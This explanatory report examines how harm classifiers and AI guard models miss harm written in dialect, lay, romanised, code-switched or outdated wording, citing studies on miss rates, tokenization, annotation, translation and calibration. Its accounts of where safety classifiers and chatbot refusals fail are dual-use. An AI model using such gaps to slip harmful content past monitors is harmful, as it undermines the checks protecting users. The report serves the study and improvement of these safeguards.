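# Lay, dialect and outdated vocabulary as blind spots in harm classifiers

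## What is a harm classifier, and what is a vocabulary blind spot?

A harm classifier is a computer system that labels a text as harmful or harmless, or gives it a harm score. The harm may be to someone else, as with threats, hate speech and scams, or to the writer, as when a message suggests a risk of suicide. Social media companies use harm classifiers to find posts that break their rules. AI companies use them to screen people's messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and to notice users in distress.

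Every harm classifier handles some ways of writing better than others. Many people describe an illness in everyday words rather than medical ones, write in dialect, mix two languages in a sentence, or use words that are older or newer than the classifier's data. A classifier has a vocabulary blind spot when it catches a harm in standard wording but misses the same harm in other words. The same weakness also leads classifiers to flag harmless speech because the words resemble abuse.

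### Where classifiers sit

The UK communications regulator Ofcom describes how a typical platform checks a post. Software first compares the post with databases of known prohibited material. If nothing matches, the post goes public, usually within seconds, and detection then depends on classifiers and user reports. A newly written sentence matches no database, so the classifier is often the only automated check on it.

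Platforms are now extending these systems to far more languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online and can interpret regional slang, while its older ones covered about 80 languages. People still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta gives no miss rates by language, so the 98% figure doesn't show how much harm the systems catch.

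A harm classifier can check the user's message to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the first as an input guard and the second as an output guard. Some products use both. The output guard matters because an innocent-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer.

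In crisis screening, a flag leads to an offer of help. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small model over active conversations and shows the user a banner pointing to helplines when the model detects possible suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process with more steps. An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, trained staff review the situation, and if they agree, that person receives a short notice. Staff review only what the software flags, so they will not see a cry for help through this process if the software misses it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. Outsiders have little means of checking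 how well such systems work. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, notes that chatbot products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways.

### From word lists to written policies

The simplest harm classifier is a word list. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), gives the example of a rule that blocks any comment containing a particular word. Many services start with such rules because they are cheap and easy to scale, but the rules match words regardless of meaning. A list that includes "murder" flags the British remark "I could murder a curry" and misses any threat that contains no listed word.

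A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns to approximate the decisions of reviewers who have labelled a sample of posts "abusive" or "not abusive". The best-known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it scores a short text with no information about who is speaking to whom. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain it, since slurs and coded language change, but did not number the versions. When other researchers rescored one collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An old miss rate may therefore be a poor guide to the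 current system. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

Guard models are language models trained or instructed to classify users' messages to an AI system and the system's responses. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), the first was Llama Guard in 2023, which sorted harm into six categories. Language models learn from a vast amount of ordinary text before they are given any labelled examples of harm, so their vocabulary is much wider than that of a classifier trained only on labelled posts. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents guard models in three sizes, trained on more than 1.19 million labelled samples and supporting 119 languages and dialects.

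The newest kind of harm classifier is a language model that reads a written policy. The operator describes what counts as a violation, and the model reasons from that description to a label, so the operator can change the rules without retraining it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two such models and reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better on a given task. Reasoning also takes a lot of time and compute, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers internally to select which content a similar model, Safety Reasoner, assesses. If the small classifier doesn't flag a message in dialect, the larger model never assesses it, even if it might have understood the wording.

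### Kinds of wording

"Standard wording" means the standard form of a language or the professional vocabulary of a field, depending on the comparison. People depart from it in at least six ways. The examples below are harmless or mild.

| Kind of wording | What it is | Example | Standard equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | Everyday words for something that has a technical name | "My nerves are bad" | "I have anxiety" |
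| Dialect | Words or grammar of a regional or social variety | "The bairn was greeting all night" (Scots) | "The child was crying all night" |
| Code-switched | Two or more languages in one conversation or sentence | "Estoy cansada, I need a day off" | "I'm tired, I need a day off" |
| Romanised | Latin letters for a language usually written in another script | "Mujhe neend nahin aa rahi" (Hindi) | The same sentence in Devanagari script: "I can't sleep" |
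| Outdated | Words that have largely dropped out of use | "She suffers from melancholia" | "She has depression" |
| Newly coined | Words or senses too recent for older data | "I was doomscrolling until two" | "I kept reading bad news until two" |

The Scots example shows why a dictionary of rare words would not be enough. "Greeting" is a common English word, so a system that covers only its standard sense has no basis for treating it as unknown. The kinds of vocabulary also overlap. A teenager in Delhi may start a message in romanised Hindi, switch to English halfway through and finish with a word coined last month.

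### Measuring misses and false alarms

In a constructed example, a system receives 100 harmful messages, 80 in standard wording and 20 in dialect. It catches 76 of the standard messages and 8 of the dialect ones.

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a system flags, here 84 out of 100, or 84%. The miss rate is the rest, 16%. Both figures look respectable until we split them. Recall is 95% in standard wording (76 of 80) and 40% in dialect (8 of 20), which means that harm in dialect is twelve times as likely to get through. The overall figure hides this because it is an average weighted by the number of messages:

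0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84

If dialect made up only 5% of the harmful messages, the same system would reach an overall recall of about 92%. The smaller a community is, the better the headline number looks, with no change at all in how well the system protects that community. (Twenty messages are too few to pin down the 40% itself.)

Recall doesn't measure false alarms. If the example also included 900 harmless messages and the system flagged 36 of them, its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, would be 4%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, would be 84 of 120, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.76 here. F1 is low if either one is low.

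Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common harm is. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial system, Tuteliq Detect, on 2,332 synthetic cases in English, Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian. For English social engineering, in which someone manipulates a victim into handing over information or access, the system caught 92.5% of harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Precision was 95.7% on a test set that was about half harmful. If only 1% of 10,000 messages were harmful, the same rates would mean catching about 93 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagging about 426 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The harmless test cases were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. A contractor engaged by the system's vendor commissioned and paid for the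 study.

Many classifiers give each text a score, and the operator chooses a threshold at or above which the system flags a text. A higher threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase misses, and a lower one does the opposite, according to Google's material for developers. Researchers use AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, to judge the scores independently of any threshold. Google's *Classification* describes AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

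A classifier can score every harmful case above every harmless one and still miss harmful cases. In the gambling-harm category, Tuzhykov measured an AUC of 1.000 on English text, yet the system missed 14.4% of harmful cases. Whether a case counted as flagged depended on the action the system recommended, and for the missed cases it recommended none. An AUC near 0.5 is a worse problem, because then no threshold will separate harmful from harmless cases.

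One experiment puts three of the four kinds of classifier side by side. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on HateCheck, a public set of short test statements. The harmful cases were implicit hate, with no slur, profanity or explicit insult. The harmless ones were contrast cases, which share words or form with hateful statements; one example is a post that quotes hate in order to reject it. These are the English results:

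| System | Kind | Implicit hate missed | Contrast cases flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex lexicon | Word list | 60.7% | 52.7% | gives no score |
| XLM-RoBERTa toxicity model | Trained classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Guard model | 15.0% | 41.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Guard model | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | Guard model | 0.7% | 60.7% | 0.87 |

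PolyGuard missed almost no harmful statements, but it flagged six in ten harmless ones. The word list missed many harmful statements and also flagged many harmless ones, and the trained classifier was barely better than chance at ranking harmful statements above harmless ones. The guard models did clearly better, even though their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, which sells harm detection, but the systems and test statements are public, so others can repeat the work.

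### What counts as a blind spot

To show a blind spot, a tester has to change only the wording and keep the meaning, situation, system, threshold and policy the same. If the system then flags the standard version and passes the other, the wording made the difference. Tuzhykov came close to this design by testing 238 English cases and their Ukrainian translations. The system judged only the English version correctly in 4 pairs and only the Ukrainian version correctly in 7, which is no sign of a blind spot. A single pair would prove little either way, since decisions on 3.2% of all cases varied across three identical runs.

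Matched pairs are rare, and much of the evidence compares sets of messages written separately. The larger Qwen3Guard model in the table missed 8.6% of implicit hate in English. Sabadin and colleagues found that it missed 77.1% on the Hindi test set, which is in Latin letters. The Hindi cases are not translations of the English ones, so some of the gap could come from differences in content. But native speakers labelled the Hindi cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 (the average of their accuracy on harmful and on harmless cases), so people who read the language could usually tell which cases were hateful.

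A change of wording can also make a system flag more text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote prompts for image generators in several dialects of English while keeping their meaning. One text filter detected less harm in dialect. Another wrongly flagged 32.4% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with 15.6% in standard American English, but its false-positive rate fell for Jamaican English.

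Some misses have nothing to do with vocabulary. When the request declared no setting for the conversation, Tuteliq Detect caught 95.1% of perpetrators' messages across all its languages but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. This serious weakness depends on who is speaking. A system that misses a kind of harm however it is worded has a general gap, not a vocabulary blind spot.

Disagreement about what counts as harm can also look like a blind spot. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. To find such texts, Qwen Team trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and marked the cases where their labels conflicted. Users can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the largest model's F1 (on a scale of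 0 to 100) rises from 68.9 in strict mode to 82.8 in loose mode, but on Aegis, another benchmark, it falls from 91.4 to 76.0. The model is the same in both modes, and the results move in opposite directions because the benchmarks use different definitions of harm. To tell this kind of disagreement from a blind spot, one can ask the people who apply a policy whether they would call the same message harmful if it were written in standard language. If they disagree about that, the dispute is about the policy, and adding vocabulary to the classifier won't resolve it.

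Vocabulary blind spots also differ from deliberate evasion, in which a person disguises a message to get past the filter. A grandmother who writes about her "nerves" is using the word she has always used.

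## Why does a change of wording hide harm from a classifier?

"Ah'll skelp ye the morn" is a mild threat in Scots, meaning "I'll smack you tomorrow". A Scottish reader understands it at once. An automated system may check it against a word list, split it into pieces for a language model or translate it into English before comparing a score with a threshold. The system can miss the threat at any of these steps. It can also miss the threat because of developers' earlier decisions about which texts the model would learn from and who would label them.

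### A word missing from the list

A word list catches the Scots verb "skelp" only if someone has added it. HurtLex, the word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested, was translated semi-automatically from an Italian lexicon into more than fifty languages. That method finds equivalents of Italian insults, but it has no obvious way to find a word like "skelp". The list also matched nothing in Hindi typed in Latin letters, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari.

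Longer word lists catch more harm but also flag more harmless text. The researchers had removed very common words, such as "people", from the English list. With those words restored, the share of implicit hate the list missed fell from 60.7% to 45.7%, but the share of harmless contrast cases it flagged rose from 52.7% to 70.2%. Adding "skelp" would cause fewer false alarms than adding "people", because it rarely means anything else. But a distress screen that listed the Scots word "greeting" (crying) would flag every mention of greeting cards.

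### A word broken into pieces

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces.

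Which words count as rare depends on the text used to build the vocabulary. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, show that "lmao" is one token when the vocabulary comes from Twitter and three when it comes from Wikipedia. The reverse is true for "precursor". "Jumper", the British word for a sweater, became a single token only when they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

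A model can learn what a sequence of word pieces means if the sequence appears often enough in its training data. The sequence that makes up a rare word seldom appears there, while the individual pieces occur in many unrelated words. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenizers, attributes part of the damage from typing errors to this kind of splitting. Errors and similar noise cut performance by 0.21 on average in languages other than English and by 0.15 in English.

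The measured effect of dialect is small. Wegmann and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same. With the best settings, the average score was 81.7 on the original texts, 79.7 on versions in five dialects of English and 68.4 on versions with typing errors. Whether the tokenizer's vocabulary came from Twitter, Wikipedia or medical abstracts made almost no difference. But none of the tasks involved detecting harm, and the test hardly covered unfamiliar words, because software produced the dialect versions using rules that mainly alter grammar ("How do I hire me an ethical hacker?").

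### Gaps in what the model has read

A language model learns what "skelp" means from the words around it in its pretraining text, the ordinary writing, mostly from the web, that it is trained on first. Developers filter that text, often by vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of open models, describes two versions of such a filter. The strict version removes any document with two or more terms from a blocklist. The milder version passes those documents to a trained classifier, which keeps more of the harmless ones but also more of the unwanted ones.

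A filter of this kind can remove the pages where people use, quote or explain an expression. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual vocabulary and two trained classifiers. They ran these filters and three guard models on English sentences that mention gender or regional origin, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged and another 257,210, from the same documents, that passed all four.

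The audit measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two systems would produce by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Pair of systems | κ |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Sexual-vocabulary list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
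| Sexual-vocabulary list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Sexual-vocabulary list and Llama Guard | 0.25 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, two modern guard models, agreed more closely with a plain word list than with Llama Guard, a third guard model. This suggests, but does not prove, that they react to single words. Sexual texts tend to contain sexual words, so a system that correctly classified texts by their meaning would also agree with the list fairly often. The other three filters agreed only weakly with the guard models.

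The sexual-vocabulary list flags mentions of some groups far more often than mentions of others. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, it flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (those whose gender matches their sex at birth). The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The slur list flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender ones (5.7%) because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people. These rates apply only to sentences the filters had already flagged, not to the web as a whole. They also do not show how many flags were mistakes, since pornographic advertising may mention some groups more often.

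To look for mistakes, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. One classifier had flagged a plain description of how clinicians examine a wart, which a student wanted to keep as health information. These percentages are not false-positive rates, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students considered the downsides of removing a sentence as well as its harm.

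Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so they did not measure whether the missing pages lead to a classifier that recognizes fewer expressions, though that is a reasonable inference.

### Labels from people who do not know the expression

A classifier that has seen few labelled examples of an expression relies on the patterns most common in its training data. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier test of four systems on HateCheck. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, but they correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves in a friendly way. Sabadin and colleagues explain that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but very few friendly slurs, so the systems learned that swear words can be innocent but not that slurs can be.

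The training labels may be wrong. An annotator in Texas who doesn't know the Scots word "skelp" may label a threat containing it as harmless, and the classifier will learn from that label. Arabic is a good test case because its regional dialects are not always mutually intelligible and dataset builders often assign texts to annotators at random. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, scored sentences from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal) and checked how often all annotators chose the same label. In 8 of 12 sets of labels for tasks such as hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment, agreement fell clearly as sentences became more dialectal.

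The fall was most consistent for texts that the majority labelled neutral or inoffensive. An annotator has to understand all of a sentence to call it harmless, but can call it offensive after recognising a single insult. The researchers give the example of a dialect sentence that contains the standard Arabic for "you insect". Labels made this way could teach a classifier to detect standard insults in dialect text but miss dialect insults. However, high agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because annotators who all miss the same expression will still agree.

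Annotators who agree that a text is in a dialect may still disagree about whether it is appropriate. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining text, reports good agreement on whether a text was in the dialect (κ of 0.75 for a yes-or-no judgement) but very little on whether it was appropriate (0.19). The choice of annotators also affects the classifier trained on their labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on the same texts with labels from different groups. The models' performance differed significantly with the annotators' first language, age and education.

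### Meaning lost in translation

Some systems translate a message into English before passing it to an English classifier. If the translator turns "Ah'll skelp ye the morn" into "I'll see you tomorrow", the classifier will correctly label the translation as harmless and miss the threat in the original message.

Translation is still often the better choice. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, used toxic comments written by real users to compare translating text for an English classifier with classifying it in the original language. The best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best available original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the latter had not been trained on the same kind of text as the test. When it had, translation did better in only 3 of 7 languages. The benefit also grew with the quality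 of the translation and the amount of online text in the language, so translation helps least in languages where other resources are scarcest. Some language models also refused to translate toxic text.

These results describe whole languages, and slang may fare worse. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that meaning drifts most in dialect, in mixed-language text and in languages with complex word forms. Translation researchers use the term "deleted toxicity" when the output contains fewer toxic items than the original. But *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, measures only added toxicity, because users complain more when a translation inserts an insult than when it drops one. Dropped insults matter more in moderation, because the classifier misses them.

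### A low score or an unknown word?

When a harmful text scores below the threshold, either of two quite different faults may be to blame.

In a constructed example, a classifier scores four harmful texts in standard wording, four in dialect and a number of harmless texts in both.

| Texts | Scores | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, standard | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
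| Harmful, dialect | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Harmless, both | All below 0.2 | None | None |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses half the harmful dialect texts. Yet every harmful text scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. The classifier can separate harmful from harmless texts, but it is poorly calibrated, meaning that the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in the two language varieties. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all the harmful texts without flagging any harmless ones.

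In real traffic, the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap more. If some harmless texts in standard language scored 0.4, a threshold of 0.25 would flag them. The operator would then need a separate threshold for dialect and a way to tell which messages are in dialect.

Changing a classifier's threshold does not help when it doesn't know the word that makes a message harmful. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a learned weight for each word and ignores words that were not in its training data. It receives "Ah'll skelp ye" ("I'll smack you") and "Ah'll hap ye" ("I'll wrap you up warm"). If it has never seen "skelp" or "hap", it scores both messages on "Ah'll" and "ye" alone and gives them the same score, so any threshold will flag both or neither. A modern model that splits words into pieces will probably give the two messages slightly different scores, but if it has not learned what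 the words mean, the difference would not indicate which message is harmful.

Poor calibration also occurs in real systems. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six languages with little online text, such as Swahili and Khmer. The researchers examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, to find out whether the models had failed to recognise the harm. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts in the ten widely used languages, then drew a line between the two averages. A prompt's position along that line was its harm score.

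The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the six languages, with AUCs far above chance. But the harmful prompts scored lower than their counterparts in the widely used languages, much like the dialect texts in the constructed example. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the language often improved classification.

Recalibration did not fix every case. Separation was sometimes weak, and some prompts still got an answer after the researchers artificially strengthened the harm signal. The study also tested chat models' refusals in separate languages, not how harm classifiers handle dialect. A trained classifier can have both poor calibration and weak separation. Sabadin and colleagues found that one toxicity model gave harmless contrast cases a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, while its ranking was close to chance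 in every language.

### How much each cause contributes

Most experiments look at one cause at a time. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate several at once in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam result depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty, neither of which an examiner can observe directly. The researchers treat each chat model as a pupil, each harmful prompt as a question, and a safe answer as correct.

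The data came from MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. The researchers ran 16 models from five companies under various settings, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt, about 1.9 million in all. Another language model graded the answers. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α is how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

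| Term | Meaning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | Models that refuse one type of harm mostly refuse the others |
| δ | The model's gain or loss in a particular language | GPT and Claude models tend to lose outside English; Grok and DeepSeek models tend to gain |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English | Serves as the baseline |
| γ | The language's overall difficulty | Up to about 0.7 in size |
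| τ | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language | Median size 0.46; the largest values exceed 8 |

For example, if a prompt has the average α of 2.72 and a model's ability exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 1 in English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2.72), or 94%. If the prompt has a τ of 0.46 in Thai and nothing else changes, that margin shrinks to 0.54 and the chance falls to 81%.

The study tests possible explanations for τ, the prompt-specific part of the safety gap, but does not divide the whole gap into percentages. Translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. The language and the type of harm together explain 8.2%, which leaves most of the variation specific to individual prompts. τ has almost no correlation (0.01) with how many more tokens a prompt takes up in translation, which is further evidence against splitting words into more tokens as a major cause.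 Disagreement between automated graders correlates only weakly with τ (about 0.10).

The 1% for translation may understate its effect. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found nearly nine in ten good, so translation quality had little room to explain differences. A bad translation could still do a lot of damage. Average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and that prompt had one of the highest τ values in the study. A live translation system could well distort slang more than the translations prepared for this test did.

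Some prompts had a high τ despite a perfect translation. Native speakers examined 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in the other language. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat these mismatches as only a plausible contributor to the high τ.

Safety also did not always weaken outside English in their results. English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. A check of the Grok models' answers showed that failure to understand the other languages explained very little of this pattern.

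Like Aziz and colleagues, they measured refusals by chat models, and their prompts are translations rather than messages people wrote in their own words. Their model also has no separate terms for pretraining filters or annotators' mistakes, so it can show that a prompt is harder in Javanese than in English, but not which stage of training made it harder.

### Would more data be enough?

A shortage of data causes these failures when the classifier doesn't know the words. But classifiers also misread dialects of English, which has more data than any other language. Some have labelled African American English offensive up to twice as often as other English. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the problem is partly what classifiers learn from the data, not only the amount of data.

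A model can be trained on billions of words of standard English and still not learn Scots words such as "skelp". The failure on dialects therefore rules out more English as a fix, but more text in each dialect might still work.

Even text in the right dialect won't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose that 90 of every 100 messages containing "skelp" are threats, but annotators who don't know the word mark only 30 as harmful. A classifier trained on 100 messages labelled this way would estimate the risk at 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Training it on 10,000 such messages would reduce the standard error to 0.46 points but leave the estimate at 30%, far below the true 90%.

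The origin of the training text also matters. PolyGuard's training data included Arabic and Hindi, yet in Sabadin and colleagues' tests the model ranked harmful texts above harmless ones only slightly better than chance in Arabic and in romanised Hindi. Much of the multilingual training data for such guard models is machine-translated from English. Even a large set of Hindi sentences translated from English can lack the phrases that a teenager in Delhi would type.

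## How far does everyday health language differ from professional terms?

Health researchers have been measuring the gap between everyday and professional wording since the late 1990s. Patients had begun to look up their illnesses online, but the pages they needed often used doctors' words. In *Exploring and Developing Consumer Health Vocabularies*, Zeng and Tse (2006) argued that software needed a consumer health vocabulary, a list that links lay health terms to professional medical concepts. With such a list, a search for "belly button" also finds pages about the navel, a medical record can display "itching" to the patient instead of "pruritus", and a program that takes a patient's history can interpret "hole in the heart".

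In small experiments, professional health terms sometimes gave better search results than lay ones. Patrick, Monga and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Controlled Vocabulary Resources for Development of a Consumer Entry Vocabulary*, typed five lay phrases about diabetes and their professional counterparts into the search engine AltaVista. They counted how many of the first 20 results came from universities, governments or nonprofit professional bodies. The professional term did better in all five pairs. For example, "juvenile diabetes" found six such sites, while "diabetes in children" found one. In a later experiment, cited in *Consumers' Use of UMLS Concepts on Social Media*, about 40% of queries gave better results after researchers reworded them in professional terms. The rest did not improve, so wording was only part of the problem.

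### From a search log to a medical concept

In 2008 the only open, non-commercial list of this kind was the Open Access and Collaborative Consumer Health Vocabulary. *Term Identification Methods for Consumer Health Vocabulary Development* (Zeng, Tse and colleagues, 2007) describes how the researchers collected terms for it. They began with a year of searches on MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site for the public. Software compared these searches with the UMLS, the library's collection of linked medical vocabularies, ignoring small differences such as punctuation and word endings. The researchers then broke the unmatched searches into strings of one to five words and removed any string already in the UMLS, which left 18,454 candidates.

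Many of these strings were fragments, so six researchers voted on which ones were valid terms. A term had to be a grammatical unit, have a meaning of its own and belong to medicine. The researchers accepted "bypass surgery" but rejected "fever in". They also rejected "pox vaccine", because it occurs only inside longer terms such as "smallpox vaccine". Misspellings such as "Chron's disease" could be accepted with a special label. A unanimous vote by at least three reviewers settled a case, and the whole group discussed the rest until they agreed. They accepted 753 of the 1,893 strings they decided on.

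The researchers then trained a statistical model on these decisions. It used grammar and how often a string appeared inside longer ones. The model ranked accepted strings above rejected ones with an AUC of 0.955, so future reviewers could start with the strings most likely to be accepted.

Two features of the method favour widely used words. The reviewers considered only strings that appeared more than 50 times, which would exclude most words that only one family or village uses. The reviewers were also all researchers, because the project had no budget to ask laypeople.

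The last step is to map each accepted term to a UMLS concept, which is a single meaning with its own identifier and a set of terms that express it. Keselman, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Consumer Health Concepts That Do Not Map to the UMLS*, describe four possible results:

| Result | Lay term | Professional vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same concept | "Pain" | "Pain" |
| Different word, same concept | "Nosebleed" | "Epistaxis" |
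| Same word, different concept | "Leg" (the whole limb) | "Leg" (only the part between knee and ankle) |
| No matching concept | "Cure" | None |

Software that compares only spelling will link "leg" to the wrong concept, the lower leg, and give no sign of the error, because it finds the word in the UMLS.

### Words, meanings and explanations

Zeng and Tse distinguish three levels at which patients and professionals can misunderstand each other. In a lexical mismatch, they use different words, as when a patient says "pain killer" and a doctor says "analgesic".

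In a semantic mismatch, lay people and professionals use the same word with different meanings. Many people use "depression" for sadness, while a clinician may mean a depressive disorder. "Negative" sounds like bad news to a patient, but on a test report it means the test did not find the condition.

An explanatory mismatch is a difference in how people think the body or an illness works. Zeng and Tse retell the case of an older woman in hospital with pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. Her medical team told her she had "water in the lungs". She began making herself vomit and urinating frequently in bed, and when staff asked why, she said she was trying to help remove the water. Her father and husband were both plumbers. The staff had chosen everyday words she knew, so a better dictionary would not have prevented the misunderstanding.

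### How large is the gap?

According to Zeng and Tse, early studies consistently found that professional vocabularies lacked 20% to 50% of lay health expressions. The range is wide partly because the studies drew expressions from different sources and matched them in different ways.

Tse and Soergel (2003), in *Exploring Medical Expressions Used by Consumers and the Media*, collected 1,936 posts from 12 online health forums and 208 articles, advertisements and leaflets for the public. Fourteen laypeople, two per document, marked about 100,000 medical expressions, counting repeats. The two readers' choices agreed completely in only 55% of cases and not at all in 23%, so even deciding what counts as a medical expression was difficult.

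The researchers reviewed over 81,000 of these and mapped more than 75% to a UMLS concept with the same or nearly the same meaning. They also compared the lay concepts with those in two professional vocabularies and found an overlap of about 80%. But about half of the shared concepts had lay terms that differed from the technical ones, such as "throw up" for vomiting.

Coverage looks lower if each distinct expression counts only once. In the forum posts, close matches covered 84% of occurrences but only 36% of distinct terms. The 36% is probably too low. If 64% of the 24,952 distinct terms had no close match, they would make up at least 29% of the 55,054 occurrences, but only 16% of occurrences lacked a close match. The discrepancy probably arose because the researchers had time to review only 65% of the forum terms. Dividing 36% by 0.65 gives a rough corrected figure of 55%, still far below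 84%. The gap remains because common words such as "doctor" are easy to cover and recur constantly, while 74% of the distinct expressions appeared only once.

Some concepts have far more wordings than others. In the MedlinePlus searches, "kidney stones" accounted for over 95% of the expressions likely to refer to that condition. Tse and Soergel found the greatest variety in descriptions of sensations and changes. People wrote "terrible pain" or "so much pain", and said that a level that had risen "went up" or was "off the charts". People probably describe emotional distress in many ways too, as they do pain, so it would be hard to cover with a list of terms.

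Patrick and colleagues found much lower coverage for diabetes. They took lay terms from 1,500 emailed questions and 348,000 web searches, and physicians' terms from 25,000 clinical notes. They matched 86 lay terms with 125 physicians' terms to make 225 pairs with the same or closely related meanings. They then tested whether existing vocabularies, supplemented with folk terms from the *Dictionary of American Regional English*, could link the terms in each pair. The supplemented UMLS linked 51 pairs, or about 23%, and the supplemented Eurodicautom, the European Commission's terminology database, linked 16%.

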